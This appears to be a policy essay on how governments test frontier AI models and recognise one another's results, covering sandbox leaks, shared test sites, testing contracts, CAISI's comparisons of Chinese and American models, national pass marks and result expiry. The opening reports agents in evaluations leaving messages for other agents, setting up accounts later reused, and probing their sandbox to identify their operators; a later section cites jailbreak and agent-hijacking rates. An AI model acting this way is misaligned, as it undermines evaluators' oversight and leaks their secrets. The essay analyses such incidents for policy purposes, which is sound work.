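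An agent with an internet connection can also leak the test. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. In a separate experiment in April, an agent in an AISI sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. If that agent had been able to post online, it could have leaked the institute's secrets without the help of a human spy.

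Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics thought AISI should obviously have kept the models off the open internet, particularly after a similar incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It also notes that AISI published some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done after their own incidents. The criticism of the set-up is fair, but AISI's detailed public account gave other institutes a chance to correct the same weakness before it caused them trouble.

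AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control over which parts of the internet agents can reach, added live monitoring of tests, and reviewed the design of its tests and their environments. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. By 1 October AISI had resumed most of its testing, though some security work remained.

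### Whether a shared site would be safer

With a jointly owned site, fewer places would hold each secret, but a single leak could expose many secrets. Suppose ten institutes each have one private set of questions, and any institute or shared site has a 2% chance of a leak that exposes everything it holds.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of sets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each institute keeps only its own set | 18.3% | 0.2 |
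| Every institute holds copies of all ten sets | 18.3% | 1.8 |
| One shared site holds all ten sets | 2.0% | 0.2 |

The shared site is much safer than giving everyone copies. On average it leaks no more sets of questions than institutes that share nothing, but any leak exposes all ten sets. A site with ten countries' questions and several companies' weights would also attract more determined spies and employ people from many countries, so its real risk could well be higher than 2%. Under these assumptions, though, the risk would have to exceed 18% before sending copies to everyone became safer.

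Bucknall and colleagues, writing about rival countries, add that a partner could hide a backdoor (a secret means of access) in infrastructure they build together. Allies would have less reason to do this, but a developer would still want its own engineers to inspect the site before sending its model weights there.

The summer's incident suggests that relying on a single test site is also risky. AISI's pause lasted about two months, longer than the six weeks before Heron's release. If AISI had been the only site for ten governments, none of them could have run those tests on Heron in time. With two sites, one could keep testing while the other made repairs, unless both had the same flaw.

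The owners could also avoid storing questions and models at the site between tests. Each institute could bring its questions for a test and take them away afterwards, and the developer could supply Heron's weights in encrypted form and withdraw the key when the test ended. Someone who broke in during a test could still find one model and one set of questions, but not ten countries' work and every model the site had tested.

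## Rival companies and the governments behind them

A perfectly secure test of Heron could still be unfair. The testers could go easy on Heron because its developer pays them, or because they will need access to its next model. A government could also run honest tests but favor its own industry by choosing which models to test, what to compare them with and which results to publish. These problems need different remedies. Paying testers from a common fund would make them less dependent on the developer but would not stop a government from publishing only the scores of foreign models.

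### Why a developer might hand over a model

The most predictable drawback is delay. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the US government can have up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. That spring, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. A 30-day wait would use up about an eighth of that lead, and a 90-day wait more than a third. American companies are usually much closer to one another, so Heron's developer will care most about whether its American competitors have to wait as long.

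Each test also gives more people access to the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, and that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Governments can also share test results. Alder reported for FedScoop that AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and gave the results to the American institute.

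A published comparison could embarrass a developer or help it sell its model. In July 2026 CAISI published scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1%. A security company might use those scores to choose which model to buy, and a government might use them to decide which models to restrict.

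Developers also get free expert help. NIST (2025) says that tests by CAISI and AISI led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI confirms that it used lessons from such work in its safeguards for AI agents. The tests also help a company's reputation. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers about outside testing, OpenAI listed both governments' institutes and several private testers. Another answer in the survey did not identify the testers, so readers cannot judge whether they were independent.

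### What the testing agreements disclose

OpenAI has published parts of its contracts with private testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The confidential material includes anything an unreleased model produces, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract. A separate, less restrictive excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers and says payment never depends on the result.

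OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and accuracy, but the approval clause it published does not limit the reasons it can refuse approval. A tester who found a serious problem in Heron before release might therefore need the developer's permission to tell anyone. SecureBio's rule that developers can't remove unfavourable findings is much better.

The terms for government institutes are harder to find, but Britain published its agreement with Google DeepMind in full. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The agreement lasts 36 months, but it is voluntary and not legally binding. It does not cover whether AISI may publish its results or whether Google DeepMind may review them first.

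The same document covers possible uses of Google's Gemini models in government departments and a version that follows England's school curriculum. It says that taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in competitive processes. That promise is sensible, but a government still has reason to avoid a quarrel with a company when it hopes to use the company's products and depends on its goodwill for tests.

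When NIST announced CAISI's May 2026 round of agreements, it said that CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. The text of the agreements does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what changed, whether a developer can block a report, or which other agencies receive the results.

The newer American review process is secret by design. The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers, according to a Republican senator's letter to the White House (Budd, 2026). Officials announced no agreements after their August meeting with AI companies, according to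 Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web objects that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge such a process. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but if officials ask Heron's developer to wait, the developer needs to know that a competitor's model had to pass the same test.

### The threat to Canadian aircraft

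In January 2026 President Trump used aircraft certification to put pressure on Canada in a trade dispute. Transport Canada, the country's regulator, had not yet approved four business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company. On 29 January Trump wrote that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly refused" to certify them. Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026) reported that he threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft sold in the United States and said the US would decertify new planes made in Canada.

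The main target was Bombardier, a Montreal company whose Global jets compete directly with Gulfstream's. Bombardier could already sell them in both countries. As CP24 (2026) pointed out, any delay in certification can put a manufacturer at a disadvantage, so Transport Canada's delay helped Bombardier, intentionally or not.

Trump's threat to decertify Canadian aircraft alarmed people well beyond the two companies. American officials later clarified that aircraft already in service could keep flying (Domain-b's *Trump threatens aircraft tariffs and Canadian plane decertification in Gulfstream dispute*). It was doubtful whether a president could legally decertify aircraft, because the FAA normally decides on certificates, on safety grounds (Flying's *Trump Threatens to Decertify Canadian Aircraft*). Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said he did not interfere in certification, though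 he had been in touch with the manufacturers (Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026).

Transport Canada approved the two older Gulfstream models in mid-February and the two newer ones, the G700 and G800, on 23 February, 25 days after the threat. Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026) noted that the approval let the White House claim a win. There was a real technical question, since the FAA had raised concerns about de-icing on the G700 and G800 and had itself certified them only conditionally, according to Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs*. The timing doesn't show whether Transport Canada gave in or was about to finish its work anyway.

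That doubt damages recognition even if nobody did anything wrong. Passengers want to know that Canadian engineers were satisfied with the de-icing, and the threat made this harder to believe. An American government could do the same with AI by refusing to recognise any Japanese tests until Japan accepted CAISI's result for Heron. A recognition agreement should therefore let a country withdraw recognition only for published safety reasons, and only from the models or testers those reasons concern.

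### How CAISI has tested Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Most of these are open-weight, so CAISI rarely needs the developers' permission to test them.

| Chinese model and date of report | American models compared | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
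| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40.0% on the Cybench hacking puzzles, against 73.5%, 46.9% and 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 44% on a private software test, against 78%, 41% and 60% |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2%, 38.1% and 40.7% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, jointly with AISI | Leading American models, unnamed | 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% |

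The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions meant to hijack them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, writing in the report that including a model did not imply endorsement and that the measurements had methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk.

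*The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report industrial policy disguised as science. Hartford, who wrote it and makes uncensored open models, objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias, and did not compare DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. The last complaint goes too far, because CAISI did compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss, which is an open-weight model. The complaint about bias is fair. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, and a neutral test would have included other governments' narratives too.

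The summaries can also be less flattering than the test results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* stresses that the model lagged behind leading American ones, but its key findings omit that Kimi beat Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science and on both mathematics tests.

In 2026 CAISI began to estimate how many months Chinese models were behind. It borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

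p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these values to all the results at once, then puts ability on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models only two months old, so the choice of tests changed the estimate by six months. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to pick flattering tests. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, but one of those where V4 Pro did badly was CAISI's own and is unpublished, so DeepSeek can't check it.

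CAISI has reported results inconvenient for American companies. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but it later found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available attacks never hijacked the Chinese model, and that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking.

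NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the ability tests used American models with their outer safeguards switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, those models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. This comparison is suitable for judging which country's developers are ahead, but not for a hospital that wants to know which model a criminal would use, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards, while Kimi's did not stop it from attempting attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, also noted that the American models were unnamed. Readers could therefore link the low score to Moonshot, which makes Kimi, but could not link any score to a particular American developer.

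The main finding has some independent support. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks and also found that open-weight models trailed closed ones, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the gap had shrunk that year. Britain has less to gain than the United States from a low Chinese score, but AISI is hardly neutral, because it depends on American developers for its most important work.

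CAISI's publications are more one-sided than its testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with American developers, including some of unreleased models. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd asked the White House to let it continue, praising its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. In July CAISI still published its reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

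Others have mixed security with industrial policy more openly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss risks in Chinese models, and its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. In an introduction to a Chinese translation of that proposal, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the editor argues that such security threats ultimately serve to justify suppressing China. CAISI's numbers don't support such a sweeping charge, but Chinese readers have good reason to distrust a table of scores that appears below Lutnick's statement.

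### Remedies for a biased or dependent tester

Equal test conditions are the remedy CAISI already uses most. When it tested V4 Pro, it gave every model the same agent software and the same limit on how much text it could read and write. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own results to check the set-up.

Fair testing can require different settings for different models. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from its developer for the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Using the same prompt for every model would have penalised GLM-5.2 for no good reason. Testers could instead give every developer the same chance to suggest settings, and spend the same effort on each model. For hacking tests, they should publish two comparisons, one with the outer safeguards off and one using the publicly available versions.

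A common fund would make testers less dependent on the companies they test. Medical device certifiers have this weakness because manufacturers choose and pay them. Suppose a private tester earns £10 million a year, £2 million of it from Heron's developer. It risks losing a fifth of its income if it offends that developer. If all developers paid into a fund that hired the tester, no single developer could cut its income. The FDA has used something similar since 1992, when drug companies began paying fees towards its reviews. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. An agency that depends on fees may still want to please the industry as a whole, so governments should set the total and collect it by law.

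Assigning testers by lot stops developers from shopping for a lenient one. Esther Duflo and three other economists tried this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat from 2009 to 2011. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians repeated some of the pollution measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The economists made all these changes together and later added a bonus for accuracy, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown.

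The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would assign auditors to AI companies, but it does not exist yet. A lottery would also need enough qualified auditors to choose from. If only two firms can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one of them advises Heron's developer, only the other would be eligible. Governments could start with hacking tests, which more firms can run, and have their own institutes rerun a sample of them.

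Fixing the publication rules in advance would deal with both the government's bias and the company's. Since 2007 US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results, normally within a year, even if the treatment failed. An AI institute could similarly announce before each test which models it will compare, what it will publish and when. The developer could have ten working days to point out errors and trade secrets, but no power to remove a bad result. The institute would then say what it had left out, as METR does. If CAISI applied one such rule to American and Chinese models alike, its reports on Kimi and DeepSeek would be much more persuasive. CAISI could delay publishing the details of a dangerous attack but still name the developer whose model carried it out.

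### When the home authority should step aside

Recusal would keep a developer's own government out of the decision. Under a similar World Trade Organization rule, citizens of the countries in a dispute can't sit on the panel that hears it unless both sides agree. With recusal, American officials could not write the joint report on Heron, and neither American nor Chinese officials could write one comparing Heron with Kimi.

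One objection is that even a neutral panel could miss something important without CAISI, because the home authority knows the product best. CAISI tests American models before almost anyone else, sometimes on classified computers, and has seen some that may never reach the public. Its staff can ask Heron's engineers why a tool failed or how this version differs from the last one. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its worst-case tests of the gpt-oss models rather than repeat them because, it said, few people outside the big developers have the necessary infrastructure and skill.

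Aviation regulators follow this reasoning too, although the FAA misjudged MCAS despite being the home authority. The international review that followed still included FAA staff, who could share what they knew without controlling the conclusions.

The argument that the home authority knows a model best also counts against CAISI when it tests Chinese models, since it would imply that Chinese officials should be the ones to explain Kimi K3. In practice, open weights let foreign testers learn a great deal without those officials' help, though Moonshot's engineers could still catch a mistake in the test set-up.

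Full recusal would leave few experienced testers for the most important models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but Britain also wants Google DeepMind's help with its schools and public services. A narrower rule would work better. CAISI could test Heron, hand over its records and answer questions, while a team from at least two other countries reran some of the tasks and wrote the published comparison. CAISI could attach a dissent but not change the text. The other countries would need to agree to this rule before they knew how well Heron had done.

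## One result, several national standards for passing

Even if a neutral team writes the joint report on Heron and every government accepts its numbers, each government still has to decide what to do about them.

Suppose the report covers 180 tasks, each a step towards a dangerous attack. Heron completes 63, or 35%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 180), or about 7 percentage points, so Heron's true success rate is probably between 28% and 42%.

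A country that requires the estimate to stay below 40% would pass Heron, but one that requires the upper end of the range to stay below 40% would reject it, because the upper end is 42%. Where the law requires only that the developer has a process for managing risk, the score doesn't determine whether Heron passes.

The choice between the estimate and the upper end matters a great deal when a model is close to the limit:

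| True success rate | Chance of passing if the estimate must be below 40% | Chance of passing if the upper end must be below 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Almost 100% | 81% |
| 35% | 91% | 29% |
| 42% | 27% | 1% |

A government that looks only at the estimate will accept about a quarter of models whose true rate is 42%, which is over the limit. A government that looks at the upper end will almost never make that mistake, but it will reject most models whose true rate is 35%, which is under the limit. Which error is worse depends on how much harm an attack would do and how much the public would lose without the model.

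The stricter rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for a longer test. If Heron completed 126 of 360 tasks, its score would still be 35%, but the upper end would fall to 39.9% and it would pass. Under the looser rule, a developer that suspects its model is over the limit would have a better chance of passing with a short test, because luck affects the result more.

### The rules in December 2026

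None of the main rules that now apply to AI developers contains a number like 40%. Several contain other numbers, but these mostly determine which models the rules cover.

| Rules | Who sets the threshold | What counts as evidence | What failure can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, though the AI Office can object | The developer's assessment, outside evaluations and the AI Office's own tests | Fines, or an order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
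| US executive order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified tests of hacking ability | No penalty in the order, but officials have asked developers to limit releases |
| California | The developer | The developer's published safety framework and reports | Up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or misleading the public |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
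| United Kingdom | Nobody yet | AISI's tests of models that developers volunteer | Advice to the developer and to ministers |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which roughly means their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

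The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, but it offers developers a way to comply with the Act, and most of the relevant companies have signed it. Under the code, a developer divides each risk into measurable tiers based on what its models can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. It must add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that its testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and it can release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Heron's developer would therefore have to do something close to looking at the upper end of the range, but it would choose the 40% itself.

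Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to check such judgements. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets it test a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand access to the weights and to anything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, which would help keep the questions secret. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

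The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Because a score of 35% is not an offence in itself, the Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in its duties, for example by not dealing properly with the risk behind the score.

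It is unclear how often the AI Office will use these powers. The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and use formal powers if those are not enough. A lack of staff may also limit how often the office uses them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later, but that delay does not affect the AI Office's power to test models.

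### The United States

Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Developers of covered models can then volunteer them for review. Heron's 35% might be enough to qualify it for review, but the order doesn't set a standard that Heron could pass or fail. The order also doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

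The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework for the reviews is unpublished, but people briefed on it told Axios that it covers models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks without clearly defining either term (*Scoop*, 2026).

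The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and depend very little on AI companies for money. The proposal would give the NSA a second opinion without revealing the classified tests, though the centres and the NSA both work for the defence department.

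Others think the United States already has an unacknowledged licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, points to the June export order against Anthropic and the limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which ended in July after the administration reportedly gave OpenAI the "green light" for a full release. On the political right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the export order as establishing a de facto approval system.

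If officials can approve a model, they must have some idea of what would make them reject one, but neither the public nor America's allies know what that is. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

This could change in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask what evaluations CAISI is doing and whether staffing changes have affected its independence. The law firm also reports that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

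### California, New York and the United Kingdom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But each company decides which test results would show that a model poses such a risk, and must publish those thresholds and follow them. Heron's developer would comply with the law whether it set a threshold of 40% and used the estimate or set a threshold of 60%.

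New York's RAISE Act came closer to setting a standard. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The ban would have been hard to apply, since courts would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable, but it would have allowed New York to reject a model that its developer had accepted.

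Congress may still override both laws. A bipartisan House proposal from June would let federal law displace state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

In Britain, AISI would report Heron's 35% to the developer and to ministers, who have no published threshold to compare it with. The developer would decide whether to release the model, whatever AISI advised.

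### When developers set their own pass marks

The EU, California and New York all let developers define their own thresholds, so two models with the same score can get different verdicts in the same place. If Heron's developer sets its limit at 40% and a competitor sets its own at 30%, Heron could go on sale while the competitor's equally capable model is held back, and the competitor would lose business for being more cautious.

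There are reasons to let developers set their own thresholds for now. Nobody knows what score on a set of tasks corresponds to a given risk of a real attack, and a legislature that wrote a number into law in 2024 would have based it on models much weaker than today's. Developers can revise their thresholds quickly and know how their models fail. The EU's code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so a higher threshold should always remain.

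But a company that has spent billions on a model has an interest in finding it acceptable, and it can change its tiers as the model approaches them. The EU offers the best protection against this, because developers must justify their criteria and the AI Office can investigate the risk for itself. California's attorney general can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but the state's law does little to stop a company from writing weak ones.

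### How governments recognise security certificates

Governments that buy firewalls, smart cards and other security products have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Each wanted evidence that the products worked, and manufacturers didn't want to repeat the evaluation in every country. Several governments jointly wrote the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and agreed to recognise one another's certificates. The arrangement had 33 participants by December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some issue certificates, while others, such as Belgium and Jordan, only accept them.

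A manufacturer first writes down what its product protects and against whom. It then pays a laboratory licensed by a national scheme to check the product against those claims. A government certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The certificate includes an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which shows how closely the evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. At level 1 they do little more than check that the security functions work as described, while at level 7 they examine mathematical proofs about the design. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements behind it assumed that the computer's users were not hostile, so an office could hardly rely on it as evidence that a computer was safe from determined hackers.

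From 2000 the participants recognised certificates up to level 4. A new arrangement that took effect in September 2014 recognises ordinary certificates only up to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. One reason for the lower limit was doubt about whether laboratories in different countries were doing comparable work at the higher levels, where more depends on the evaluator's judgement. Several European countries, which knew one another's laboratories better, had a separate agreement that went up to level 4 for most products and level 7 for smart cards.

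The 2014 arrangement also relies on shared requirements for each type of product, called collaborative protection profiles. Government experts, manufacturers and laboratories write them together. A profile for firewalls, for example, sets out what a firewall must do and how to test it. Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* lists the approved profiles, including one for unlocking a device with a fingerprint or other biometric. Participants recognise evaluations against these profiles. A manufacturer that uses one can't leave out a claim its product would struggle to meet, as it could when it wrote all the claims itself.

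Finally, a participant can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own laws, and the arrangement specifically mentions products that will protect classified information as such a case. The US government can therefore buy an ordinary firewall based on a Japanese certificate and still do its own testing of equipment for its intelligence agencies.

AI institutes could copy most of this. They could write a profile for models that act as hacking agents, with a common set of tasks, a minimum level of effort to elicit the model's capabilities and a rule for reporting uncertainty. A shared profile would make developers' thresholds comparable even if the institutes couldn't agree on a single threshold. The institutes could recognise one another's results for automated tests and keep repeating the tests that need more expert judgement, as with the higher assurance levels. Britain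 could accept a Japanese result for public use of Heron but run its own tests before allowing the model on classified networks.

The comparison is weaker in one respect. A government that doubts a firewall's certificate can buy a different firewall, but if it doubts Heron's certificate, refusing to buy the model won't stop a criminal from using it.

### A common pass mark or separate verdicts

Most of the savings come from sharing the test, which takes 6,000 hours of computing whatever governments do with the result. Reading the finished report and applying a national rule to it might take a few experts a week or two. A common pass mark would be simplest for developers, because Heron would pass or fail once and its developer would not have to satisfy ten governments' separate conditions. But governments can reach different verdicts without requiring different versions of a product, as the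 return of the 737 MAX showed.

Separate verdicts are also easier to justify to voters. A country with old hospital computers has more to lose from Heron than one that has just replaced its own, and a country with few doctors may have more to gain from a powerful model. Parliaments can weigh these risks and benefits and answer to voters for the result. If an international panel set the limit at 40%, a citizen who thought it too high would have no obvious way to change it.

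A common passing standard could also be a weak one. Suppose five countries would choose limits of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. If they must agree unanimously and no limit applies until they do, the country that prefers 60% can block anything stricter. A majority vote would probably produce 40%, but few governments would let others outvote them on national security.

Recognising one another's certificates could have the same result without any negotiation. Developers would apply to the country with the 60% limit, and the other four would have to accept its verdict. Countries can avoid this by sharing the evidence but reaching their own verdicts, because a pass in the most lenient country then counts only there.

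Separate national verdicts also come under commercial pressure. A developer that wants to sell one version everywhere may build it to satisfy the strictest large market, which would give the EU influence far beyond its borders. But it might skip a small country with strict standards, and businesses there would soon ask their government to relax them. The FDA can keep its own verdict on medical devices partly because most manufacturers need American sales.

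A national verdict also protects a country's users much better than it protects people whom others might use the AI to harm. If Britain rejected Heron, British companies couldn't use it, but someone in a country that had accepted it could still use it to attack a British hospital. The same is true of biological weapons, since disease can spread across borders. For these dangers, the most lenient country in effect sets the limit for everyone, so other countries have an interest in its decision. National differences also matter less for these dangers, because no government wants to make a pandemic easier to start.

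A second verdict is still useful because it can correct a bad judgement about the shared evidence, though not an error in the evidence itself. If Japan accepted Heron and the EU rejected it on the same 35% result, both would have to explain why, which might reveal that one had overlooked the margin of error or trusted an untested safeguard. With a common pass mark, governments have that discussion only once, when they choose the number.

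The best arrangement is probably a common minimum standard for a few extreme dangers, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and separate national verdicts for everything else. Countries could set stricter standards than the minimum. Even this would be difficult while the US order rules out a mandatory licence, because the order would not require American developers to meet the minimum at home. Governments could start by publishing their thresholds in the same form, stating the tasks, the limit and whether the limit applies to the estimate or the upper end of its range. Anyone could then work out each country's verdict from a shared result.

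### How long a result stays valid

Heron's 35% result applies to one version of the model, tested with a particular set of tools on a particular date. The model and its tools can change soon after the test. With better software for planning its work, or more time for each task, Heron might complete 45% of the tasks without further training.

A test result can also become invalid even if the model hasn't changed. The tests of Fable 5's safeguards were no longer valid once Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak. Tests of what the underlying model could do without safeguards would still have been valid.

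Governments could give each result an expiry date based on how close it was to the limit. Suppose new tools and techniques raise a typical model's success rate by one percentage point a month. The result then remains good for

months of validity = (pass mark − upper end of the range) / monthly rise

A weaker model that completed 45 of the 180 tasks, or 25%, would have an upper end of about 31.3%. With a limit of 40%, its pass would last for nearly nine months at this rate. Heron's upper end is above 40%, so it would fail. Heron would pass under the looser rule, but its estimate would reach the limit in five months. Nobody knows the real monthly rise, which probably varies a lot between kinds of task. Institutes could estimate it by retesting a few older models every quarter with the latest tools.

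The EU's code takes a similar approach without the calculation. The safety margin must allow for a model's abilities improving after the assessment. Developers must also run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, computing power or changes in who has access. If a developer changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for safety, it must repeat the full assessment before releasing the change. Developers must normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the risks change significantly. US officials have encouraged developers to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release, according to Axios. That reduces the chance of testing the wrong version but doesn't address later updates.

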